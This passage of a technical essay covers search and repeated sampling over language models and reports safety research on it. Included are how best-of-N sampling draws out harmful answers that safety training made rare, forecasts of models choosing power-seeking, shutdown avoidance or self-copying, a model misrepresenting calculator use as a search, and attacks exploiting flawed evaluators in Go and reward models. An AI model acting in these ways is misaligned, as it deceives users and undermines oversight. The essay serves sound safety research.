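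The probability of 10^-18 is meaningful here because the model clearly favors some continuations over others. If it had eight equally likely continuations at every step, every path would have that probability, including any path it wrote without search.

Search is therefore limited to steps the model would produce, but it can combine them into whole answers the model would not produce on its own. In the example, the model writes each step fairly often but would practically never put them together in that way. The same arithmetic applies if the rare answer is harmful.

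Real searches fall well short of the k^T bound. The gain comes from discarding steps before an answer is finished, so the evaluator has to score unfinished answers. If it can score only finished ones, the search has to keep every branch, and 8 candidates over 20 steps make about 10^18 finished answers. A tree that grows without regard to the scores cannot beat the N-fold bound, where N is the number of finished answers it contains. If the evaluator scores unfinished answers wrongly, the search raises the probability of a bad path as quickly as it would raise that of a good path with a good evaluator.

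Selection also has little effect at steps where the model has no real alternatives. If the model already takes a step 95% of the time, selection can make that step only about 1.05 times as likely, because no probability can exceed 1. In a 20-step answer with 17 such steps and three steps that each have eight equally likely options, selection can make a path at most about 1,200 times as likely.

Many reasoning problems may look more like this. Huang and colleagues found that most continuations from the same point were near-duplicates, and that more similar continuations led to fewer distinct final answers (the average correlation was about −0.5). They then cut the number of branches wherever the candidate steps resembled each other. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, this reduced an MCTS run with Qwen3-32B from about 134,000 tokens to 14,000 without lowering accuracy, which went from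 88% to 89%.

Depth is also a limit. In an ordinary tree search, the number of branches multiplies at every level, so a finite budget runs out near the root and the model writes the remaining steps without search. The bound then contains only a few factors of k. *Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) caps the number of partial answers at each depth, so the search goes deeper but can still return to earlier branches. The table shows the paper's averages over four benchmarks of mathematics, programming and logic, with Qwen3-14B as both proposer and evaluator.

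| Method | Accuracy | Tokens the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 38.8% | 36,000 |
| Beam search | 40.7% | 48,000 |
| MCTS | 41.2% | 115,000 |
| Width-limited tree search | 45.7% | 30,000 |

Beam search also selects at every depth, but it cannot return to candidates it has dropped, and it did no better than MCTS. Searching deeper therefore explains only part of the improvement. These gains are all a few percentage points, so the large factors in the 20-step example are a poor guide to how much search helps on typical benchmarks.

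### What repeated sampling can reach

Researchers usually measure a model's reach by its coverage, or pass@k, which is the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. Brown and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model's first attempt can greatly understate its reach. In their experiments, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the software faults in the SWE-bench Lite benchmark with one attempt at each, and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%.

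Gemma-2B, a much smaller model, increased its coverage of competitive programming problems from 0.02% to 7.1% with 10,000 attempts. The N-fold bound would have allowed full coverage. Coverage probably grew more slowly because most early successes came from a few problems, which further samples often solved again.

The proposer's training did confine the search for Pythia, a family of eight older models. None of them solved any of these programming problems in 10,000 attempts per problem, which Brown and colleagues suspect is because they had seen less code in training. If a model has failed 10,000 times on a problem, its chance per attempt is probably below 3 in 10,000, but it could be far lower, and if it is low enough, no practical number of samples would help.

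On mathematics problems, by contrast, the 160-million-parameter Pythia model went from 0.27% to 57%. The higher figure may overstate the model's ability, because the test checks only the final answer, and a model with 10,000 attempts can guess many of those. Code that has to pass a set of tests is much harder to get right by luck.

High coverage leads to high accuracy only if something can recognise the correct sample. On the same kind of mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000, but neither majority voting nor choosing an answer with a reward model raised accuracy by more than about one percentage point over that range.

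A proof checker removes this difficulty for finished answers. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving theorems in the formal language Lean, uses a trained network to propose proof steps, a tree search to explore them and Lean to check them. Lean accepts only valid proofs, so a failure means that the search never reached one. But Lean doesn't show whether a valid step brings the proof closer to completion. AlphaProof therefore needs a learned value estimate to decide which unfinished proofs to extend, and the proofs it can find depend on both that estimate and the proposer.

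AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. During the contest, it trained on its own variations of the problems, so its proposer changed while it was still looking for a proof. When training continues during the search, the proposer's earlier training limits the search much less.

### Does reinforcement learning extend the proposer's reach?

Most reasoning models get further training before anyone uses them for search. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model samples answers, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. This resembles AlphaGo Zero's training, but without the tree search. AlphaGo Zero's policy came to favour moves that human players did not. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the same happens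 in language models.

They compared trained models with the models they started from, called base models, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one or a few samples, but the base models generally caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds. The table shows one run of Qwen2.5-7B, tested on 821 competition problems it had not trained on.

| Model | Correct with 1 sample | Coverage with 256 samples |
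|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 training steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 training steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training almost tripled the model's accuracy on a single attempt but reduced the number of problems it could solve within 256 attempts. On a separate set of 30 contest problems, the base version of a 7B model solved 23 and the trained version solved 19, all of which the base version also solved. In a range of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model had not solved.

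Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' high coverage. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems that the models solved, and found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of the base model's 25 problems. They also measured how probable the trained model's answers were under the base model, and found that the base model was already likely to write answers like these. That test used only two problems, so it is weak support for the broader claim.

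Their explanation rests on the difference from Go. AlphaGo Zero could begin with random moves because every random game still ends in a win or a loss. Random words almost never answer a question, so a language model needs pretraining to earn any reward. Its samples then stay close to what pretraining made likely, and training reinforces only what the model samples.

Hong and colleagues add that correct answers the model fails to sample become less likely. Probabilities sum to 1, so raising the probability of the sampled answers lowers the total probability of the others. They tested this by collecting 64 answers per problem from a 7B model and following the correct ones through 300 steps of training. The two most likely correct answers to each problem became about 1.6 times as likely, while the two least likely fell to about 0.3 times their original probability. Their mathematical argument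 assumes that training on one answer doesn't make similar answers more likely, which is often false in neural networks, but the measurements don't depend on that assumption.

The evidence that training shrinks a model's reach is less uniform than the main result suggests. Yue and colleagues also trained the same base model with six algorithms. On the 821 problems, three ended slightly above the base model's coverage of 69.1%, with the best at 69.7%. On MATH-500, all six ended above the base model. These differences are small, but they do not fit a rule that the base model always has higher coverage given enough samples. The clear losses in coverage came with longer training.

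Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a fall in total coverage can hide real gains. Training typically draws eight answers per problem. If one of the eight is correct, the estimated chance of success per sample is 1/8, and at that rate 256 samples would almost always include a correct answer. More training on that problem can add almost nothing to coverage, but it can still narrow the range of answers the model gives. Most training updates go to problems of this kind.

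In their own run, single-attempt accuracy on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth pass through the data, while coverage with 256 samples fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. During training, the model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving a larger number that the base model had solved. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, coverage rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Every sampled answer in those updates was wrong, so training presumably helped by making the model's usual mistakes less likely, which left more probability for other answers.

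Other replies report gains on particular tasks and losses on others:

- *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) trained a model that sees images to find its way through mazes. On the harder mazes the base model had no successes in 512 attempts, while the trained model solved about 10% of mazes with two turns.
- *Beyond Pass@1* (2025) found that standard training improved coverage on one set of contest problems at every number of samples up to 1,024. On MATH-500, the starting model overtook the trained one at large numbers.
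- *The Invisible Leash* (2025) found that trained models kept about 93% to 99% of the problems their base models could solve, and added new ones on selected tasks. On a puzzle about counting legs, training raised single-attempt success from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024 attempts the base model reached 40% and the trained one only 30%.

Part of this disagreement is about how low a model's success rate must be before a problem counts as unsolvable for it. A model that fails a problem 256 times may still have a success rate of up to about 1%, so a problem counted as newly solvable may already have been solvable with more samples. The mazes are better evidence of a real change, but 512 failures can't rule out a small chance of success either.

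*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) gives a reason to think the distinction matters less for long problems. The chance of getting a whole chain right falls exponentially with its length, so improving steps the model can already do may make previously unreachable solutions reachable. For example, a model that gets each of 20 steps right 60% of the time completes the chain about once in 27,000 attempts. At 90% per step, it succeeds about once in eight. The second model can't do any step that the first can't, yet 256 samples would almost certainly fail with the first model and succeed with the second. The k^T bound uses the same arithmetic, but here training improves the steps instead of a search selecting them.

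I think the replies show that reinforcement learning can extend a model's practical reach, but they don't overturn the finding that standard training often narrows it. Training on answers from a stronger model extends it more dependably. Yue and colleagues tested a 7B model trained on reasoning from the much larger DeepSeek-R1, and its coverage was well above its base model's at every number of samples. In that case, the new proposals that extended the model's reach came from outside it.

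### Leaving the proposer alone and training the evaluator

If training narrows the proposer, one alternative is to leave it unchanged and train the evaluator instead. Hong and colleagues did this with Qwen-2.5-7B as the proposer and a separate 1.5B model as the evaluator. The proposer alone answered 57.7% of MATH-500 correctly. When the evaluator chose among 16 of the proposer's answers, accuracy rose to 74.6%, almost the same as the 74.7% that a reinforcement-trained version of the proposer scored with one attempt. A perfect evaluator would have reached 88.6% with the same 16 answers.

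The comparison favours the search because it used 16 samples and the trained model used only one. Despite the method's name, these experiments also used best-of-N rather than tree search, so under the N-fold bound no answer could become more than 16 times as likely. They show how much choosing better among existing answers can achieve, but they don't test the much larger gains that step-by-step selection might allow.

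Hong and colleagues also tested their evaluator on problems that the reinforcement-trained model failed in all 16 attempts. It chose a correct answer from the unchanged proposer's answers on 6.9% of these problems, compared with 2.7% for a random choice and 1.7% for standard reward models. The published figures imply that at least one of the proposer's 16 answers was correct on about 19% of the problems. Training therefore left a 16-sample search unable to find some correct answers that the original model could still supply. But this selection makes the trained model look worse than it is, since it excludes any problems that only the trained model could solve.

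### Building answers that the model would not write in order

Best-of-N and tree search both build an answer by adding to the end of what the model has written. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search* that this keeps candidates within a narrow range of probabilities. Their method also cuts steps out of an answer, moves a step from one answer to another, and joins the start of one to the end of another. To compare these unfinished candidates, it breaks the problem into smaller goals and scores each candidate by how many it meets.

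In one of their examples, the task is to name the record label of the artist who originally recorded *Back to Bedlam*. The model answered Atlantic Records in one attempt. In another, it found that both Atlantic and Custard Records were involved, but still gave a wrong answer. The search moved the second attempt's reasoning about the two labels into the first, and the combined version gave the correct answer, Custard Records. Neither attempt contained the whole solution, though the model might well have found it if it had sampled more attempts in the ordinary way.

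The mathematical argument for confinement relies on the fact that when a model writes a long text freely, its average surprise per token, measured as the negative logarithm of the token's probability, is usually close to a typical value. Spliced answers can be more surprising because their parts were not written to follow each other. However, Xu and colleagues derive the confinement only for text written without any selection, and a tree search selects which steps to keep. In the 20-step example, the model's average surprise is 0.38 per step, but a path made entirely of unusual steps averages 2.08. A tree search with a good evaluator can therefore leave the typical range without splicing.

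They also measured the effect on 4,000 answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They defined the typical range as the middle 80% of ordinary answers, so about 10% of ordinary continuations should be more surprising than its upper limit, and 10.2% were. The share was 33.0% for candidates with material spliced in from another answer, and 27.3% when the model itself rewrote an answer using material from another one. Those rewrites contained no text from outside the model. What a model is likely to write depends on its prompt, so a search can also reach answers outside the typical range by changing the prompt.

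More surprising candidates are not necessarily better, so the accuracy results matter more. Xu and colleagues trained a 3B model on questions that require combining facts from several documents. With ordinary sampling, 93% of the groups of samples used for training contained no correct answer.

| Source of the training answers | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| No further training | 4.0% |
| Ordinary sampling | 2.1% |
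| MCTS | 4.3% |
| Search with splicing and smaller goals | 9.1% |

The method had a smaller advantage when used to answer contest mathematics problems directly. With Qwen3-14B it scored 49.4%, compared with 43.3% for MCTS and 46.7% for a majority vote. With the 4B version it tied with MCTS at 30.0%.

These comparisons changed both the evaluator and the way the search built its candidates, so the gains can't all be attributed to splicing. Xu and colleagues tested each part by removing it on a set of logic puzzles. Accuracy fell when they removed the splicing operations. When they removed the scoring by smaller goals, the method did about as well as ordinary training or worse, even though it could still produce the unusual candidates.

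## Does repeated sampling bring out behaviours that safety training made rare?

If a model gives an answer with probability p, the chance that the answer appears at least once in N samples is 1 − (1 − p)^N, whether it is correct or harmful. For a harmful behaviour with p = 1 in 10,000, that chance is about 1% with 100 samples, 9.5% with 1,000 and 63% with 10,000.

A tester who draws one answer per prompt will usually miss a behaviour that safety training made rare. Tests often use greedy decoding, in which the model picks the most probable token at each step and so always gives the same answer to a given prompt. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that sampled answers were significantly more toxic on average than greedy ones for every model tested.

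The formula assumes independent samples, but branches of a search tree share their early steps. If a behaviour depends on one of those steps, either all or none of a hundred branches may show it.

### One prompt and many prompts

On a single prompt, the chance of never seeing the behaviour falls exponentially as the number of samples, N, grows. Across a set of prompts, the share that have not yet produced it usually falls much more slowly, as a power of N. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) traces the difference to how p, the chance of seeing the behaviour in one sample, varies across prompts. The paper uses data on language models solving 128 mathematics problems and responding to 159 harmful requests.

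Suppose half of all prompts have p below 1 in 10, a quarter below 1 in 100, an eighth below 1 in 1,000, and so on. The table compares this set with a single prompt.

| Samples per prompt | Chance of not yet seeing the behaviour on one prompt with p = 1% | Share of the whole set that has not yet shown it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 77% |
| 10 | 90% | 44% |
| 100 | 37% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 11% |
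| 10,000 | practically 0 | 6% |

After N samples, the prompts that have not yet produced the behaviour are roughly those with p below 1/N. In this example, their share halves each time N grows tenfold, which is a power law with exponent 0.3. Schaeffer and colleagues prove, under mild conditions, that a power law with exponent b appears exactly when the density of prompts near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). Llama 3 8B did not follow a power law on the harmful requests. Every request succeeded within the sampling budget, so the set lacked the very low values of p that slow the rise in the average success rate.

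The same reasoning allows forecasts for larger numbers of samples. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimated the spread of p from 100 samples per request and predicted the share of requests that would succeed within 1,000 samples. The average error was 1.66 percentage points according to their abstract and 1.25 according to their introduction, compared with about 12 for a simpler method.

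### Forecasting behaviours on new prompts

A developer may test a thousand prompts and then serve billions, so the most dangerous prompts may never come up in testing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025) forecast how high p, the probability that a sampled answer shows the behaviour, will be on the worst prompt in a large deployment, even if no test answer shows it. They estimate p for each test prompt, convert it to a score of −log(−log p), and keep the ten highest scores. According to extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, these scores should lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare they are, and the researchers extend that line to make the forecast.

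Suppose one test prompt in 100 has a p of at least 10^-8, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10^-4. The exponent halves from -8 to -4 as the prompts become ten times rarer. If the line continues, it halves again to -2 for one prompt in 10,000 and to -1 for one in 100,000. So if the worst of 1,000 test prompts produces the behaviour once in 10,000 answers, the worst of 100,000 prompts would be forecast to produce it once in ten answers.

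Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models, using 100,000 generated requests about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with results from sets of up to 90,000. For the overall risk, they used sets of up to 500,000, drawn with repeats. They also generated 100,000 system prompts, the instructions that set up an assistant, and asked the model two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, including those of a baseline that fits a log-normal distribution to all the test prompts.

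| Quantity forecast | Extreme-value method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p on any harmful request | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of harmful requests with p above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer in the whole deployment | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.1 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, although 72% of the forecasts of the highest p were within a factor of 10. The method underestimated the highest p 34% of the time, while the baseline underestimated it 72% of the time. Most of these tests counted only one fixed sentence as harmful, because calculating the model's probability for a given sentence takes little computation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimated the probability of any harmful answer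 with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting needs. Its estimates for 30% of a set of 7,725 requests gave a reliable forecast of the highest probabilities in the rest.

These tests drew the evaluation and deployment prompts from the same source. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the forecast on toxic prompts from real users, scoring each by the probability that the model's reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one set, which they picked to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60. The forecast reflects only the kinds of prompt in the test set, and real prompts include rare kinds that a small test set easily misses. Jones and colleagues generated all the requests about a substance from a single instruction, so those requests probably included fewer rare kinds. Schwarzer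 and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model to make its worst cases easier to forecast. The version of this method that changes the model least reduced the squared error on the user prompts by a factor of 3.2.

OpenAI instead counts misbehaviour directly on realistic prompts. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took recent ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and later compared the rates of misbehaviour with those after release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for using the browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues attribute that error mainly to differences between the simulation and the live product. According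 to OpenAI, the method can't measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million.

Grading behaviour by severity lets researchers estimate how often rarer events happen. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, studied excessively long answers. Their method finds prompts that lead to fairly long answers, searches similar prompts for even longer answers, and multiplies the proportions that pass each stage. If 1 in 10 pass each of four stages, the method can estimate a 1 in 10,000 probability without waiting for the event to occur by chance. They obtained estimates with as few as 200 answers, and applied the method to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ten open-weight models. The estimates varied greatly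 with the distribution of prompts, so calling a behaviour rare means little without specifying the prompts.

### Exposure and amplification

Researchers have repeatedly found that drawing many samples can bring out behaviour that developers trained a model to avoid. These studies count a success if any sample shows the behaviour, but a search returns only one answer. Repeated sampling always raises the chance that the behaviour is among the candidates (exposure), but whether the system returns it more often (amplification) depends on the evaluator.

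Take best-of-N with p = 1 in 10,000 and N = 100, and the same proposer throughout.

| How the evaluator ranks the behaviour | Searches in which it is among the candidates | Share of final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Above everything else | 1% | 1% |
| No differently from other answers | 1% | 0.01% |
| Below everything else | 1% | practically 0 |

With the evaluator that ranks the behaviour first, the system returns it about 100 times as often, the most the N-fold bound allows. The indifferent evaluator leaves the rate unchanged. With the evaluator that ranks it last, the system returns the behaviour only if all 100 samples show it, which has probability 10^-400. Increasing N to 10,000 raises the chance that at least one sample shows the behaviour to 63% in all three cases, but harmful answers become more common only with the first evaluator.

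Many evaluators will fall between these cases. Suppose one scores the behaviour like a random pick from the top tenth of ordinary answers. With 100 samples, the behaviour is selected about one time in ten when it appears, so it makes up 0.1% of final answers, ten times its original rate. Increasing the budget to 10,000 samples leaves that share at about 0.1%, because many ordinary candidates then score just as well. For its share to keep growing with more samples, the behaviour has to score higher than nearly every ordinary answer.

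The growth curves for repeated sampling show how often a system would misbehave if its evaluator gave misbehaviour the highest score. They overstate the risk for other evaluators, unless candidates can do harm before one is selected. For instance, if an evaluator has to run each candidate program to score it, a harmful program could do damage even if it isn't selected.

### Rare or absent

These calculations assume that safety training lowers p, but it may instead change the kind of answer a model gives. A model that has learned to refuse may produce a hundred differently worded refusals in a hundred samples, and further sampling would then only add more.

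*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that many common training methods only shift probability between outputs, so whatever was possible before training remains possible at a lower rate. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, similarly describe alignment as pushing undesirable responses into the tails of the distribution. It is true that these outputs remain possible, but this proves little by itself, because so does nonsense that nobody will ever see a model write. Wolf (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, gives a stronger reason to care about such unlikely behaviours. Within a theoretical framework, the paper proves that for any behaviour with a probability above zero, some prompts can trigger it, and longer prompts can make it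 more likely. But the proof does not show that an ordinary search would ever use such a prompt.

Angell and colleagues gave five fairly small safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, without adversarial wording, and sampled 10,000 answers to each.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 | Requests with none in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
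| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% | 26.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% | 36.1% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% | 72.9% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% | 82.1% |

Some of the harmful answers could be false alarms by the judge model. In a test of this size, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag 63% of requests even if every answer were harmless. But the judge used here flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B, so unless it errs much more often on other models' answers, most of the Llama and Qwen results are real. For those models, safety training had made the behaviour rare on most requests without removing it.

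The last column is the best evidence here for the objection, but it does not show that the behaviour is absent. As with Pythia's 10,000 failed attempts at programming problems, p could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a best-of-100 search whose evaluator ranked the behaviour top would return it about 3% of the time. Showing that p is below one in a billion would take about 3 billion samples with no occurrences. If some prompts had p = 0, the share of prompts without the behaviour would level off as sampling increased. In the power-law example, that share would fall from 6% to 3% between 10,000 and 100,000 samples per prompt, so a flat curve over that range would be some evidence of absence.

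The result would also have to hold when someone rewords the request. Angell and colleagues had another model reword the requests without trying to defeat the training, and the estimated probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from an estimated zero to 14%. Estimates of zero also need checking because methods that search for a triggering input can miss very rare events. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) worked with small models and known probabilities between 10^-5 and 10^-9, and note that these methods often find no triggering input in this range and so return zero for something that does happen.

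Further training can reveal behaviours that sampling misses. If a behaviour comes back after training on unrelated material, the earlier training had probably suppressed it without removing it. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) tests for this by removing a deliberately planted behaviour, training the model further on 6,000 reasoning examples, and checking along the way whether the behaviour returns. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) found that most of the gains from safety training survived a later round of training for helpfulness. This supports the view that training can make a lasting change, but an average safety score could stay high even if the model still took a harmful action once in 10,000 attempts.

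The clearest evidence that a model can lack something, rather than just rarely show it, concerns knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed material related to biological threats from the data before training a model. The filtered model resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning meant to restore the knowledge. Ordinary fine-tuning on encyclopedia text did not restore it either, though it did weaken other kinds of safeguard. *Leak@k* (2025) tested models after "unlearning", which tries to remove knowledge a model already has, and concluded from sampling their answers that they had not really forgotten it. Filtering is harder to apply to a disposition such as deceiving users, because the documents that teach it cannot be separated from the rest. A model could also learn to deceive during later training if deceptive answers earn a higher reward.

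## What happens when the search trusts a wrong evaluator, and does staying near the policy help?

A search can return bad answers even if its evaluator isn't biased toward them. Ordinary scoring errors are enough, because the highest score among many candidates tends to be too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the option with the highest estimated value is, on average, worth less than its estimate, even when the estimates are unbiased. In their example, which the forum article *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three options are all worth exactly 0 and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 too high on average.

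The mistake does no harm in that example, since all three options are equally good. In a real search, quality varies too. Suppose the true quality of a model's answers follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the evaluator's score is that quality plus independent noise of the same size. On average, half of the highest-scoring answer's score is then real quality and half is noise. Suppose also that one answer in 1,000 has a flaw that the evaluator rewards, so its true quality is −3 but its score is 10.

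| Samples | Winner's score, noise only | Winner's true quality, noise only | Winner's true quality, with the rare flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | −1.1 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | −3.0 |

With noise alone, the evaluator overrates the winning answer more as the search grows, but a larger search still finds better answers. With the flaw, quality peaks at about 60 samples and then falls sharply. Someone who checked the evaluator on 100 random answers would have a 90% chance of missing the flaw.

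### Opponents trained to exploit KataGo

In Go, an opponent can look for such flaws deliberately. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. Each program could query KataGo's network on any position and used the outputs to predict KataGo's replies during its own search.

Their first attacker beat KataGo's policy without search in 99.9% of games by luring it into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. When KataGo searched with eight visits, the attacker's win rate fell to 15%, or to 88% if the attacker simulated KataGo's search exactly. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing early and trained a second attacker.

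This attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo's value network typically puts KataGo's chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker itself loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned the strategy from its games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help.

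The table shows the results of the ring attack against the original KataGo, and of new or retrained attacks against several later attempts at defence.

| Version of KataGo or defended program | Its visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| Original, 2022 | 1,000,000 | 82% |
| Original, 2022 | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
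| Trained on ring positions, May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different network design (vision transformer) | 65,536 | 78% |

Increasing the number of visits about 2,400-fold lowered the attacker's win rate against the original from 97% to 72%. The results at one and ten million visits come from 50 games each, so the difference between them could be chance. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, so this much search is rarely practical.

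Search helped at all because the rules of Go remove captured stones. Once a simulation goes past the capture, the ring is gone from the board and the value network can correctly evaluate the position as lost. But the network's error makes the search less likely to explore that far. As with the fight after Lee Sedol's move 78, we can't attribute the failure to the value estimate alone. KataGo's policy and value outputs share a network, and if that network misjudges the ring as safe, it may also give low priors to the moves that would save it.

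KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to the self-play training in December 2022, at first in 0.08% of games. The original attacker then lost all 50 games against a network from May 2023 that searched with only 32 visits. But Wang and colleagues retrained the attacker and brought its win rate back to 47% at 4,096 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found that retrained attackers kept overcoming such defenses. They also trained a different kind of attacker, which gets KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. It beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits but did less well against larger searches.

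Tseng and colleagues tried two further defences. In the first, they alternately trained an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. The final defender usually beat every earlier attacker, but the ninth attacker, trained with about a quarter of the defender's computation, won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits. A separately trained attacker won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so search did protect the defender from some attacks. The second defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer. This was also vulnerable, which suggests that the weakness comes from self-play training, or from deep learning more generally, rather than from convolutional networks. They also mention concurrent work on a hybrid of the two designs, which was more robust on a set of ring positions but still vulnerable.

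### Reward models and the best-of-N bound

In Go, a capture can expose an evaluator's mistake, but drawing more samples from a language model can't do so unless something else checks the answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to carefully measure the effect of choosing answers with a flawed evaluator. They treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true judge of quality and trained smaller models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its preferences. They then picked answers by the small model's score and checked them with the large one.

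To say how hard a search has pushed, they used the KL divergence between the selected answers and the model's ordinary ones. For best-of-N it has a simple formula. Rank all the model's possible answers by score, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. The rank u of a single random answer is equally likely to be anywhere, while the best of N has density N · u^(N−1). Averaging the logarithm of that density over the selected answers gives

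KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

If some answers tie, this is an upper bound. At N = 100 it is 4.61 − 0.99, or about 3.6 nats (units of the natural logarithm), and at N = 10,000 it is only 8.2 nats.

Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the true score follows these curves:

- d · (α − β · d) for best-of-N
- d · (α − β · log d) for reinforcement learning

Here α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. The true score rises, peaks, and then falls as the search keeps raising the small model's score. The best-of-N curve, chosen from data up to N = 1,000, correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

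The best-of-N curve falls slowly as the number of samples grows. If the true score peaks at N = 100, it still has about three quarters of its peak gain at N = 10,000 and returns to its starting level only at around N = 5 million. The rare flaw in the example above did much more damage. Larger reward models and more training data generally made the fall smaller, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

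Noise alone can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues prove that with normally distributed quality and independent normal noise, higher scores always mean higher expected quality. They attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For instance, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Their experiment can't show how far the large reward model departs from what people want.

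Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, have since proposed a law that combines the KL budget with the amount of preference data. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter judge and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the law explained 97% to 99% of the variation for both best-of-N and directly reweighting the model's answers.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out when best-of-N must get worse. Their bound on how far it falls short of a good comparison policy has two parts. The first shrinks roughly like 1/N, because more samples are more likely to include a good answer. The second grows like √(N · ε²), where ε² is the evaluator's average squared error on the model's ordinary answers. It grows because best-of-N can make any answer up to N times as likely, which can make the average squared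 error up to N times as large.

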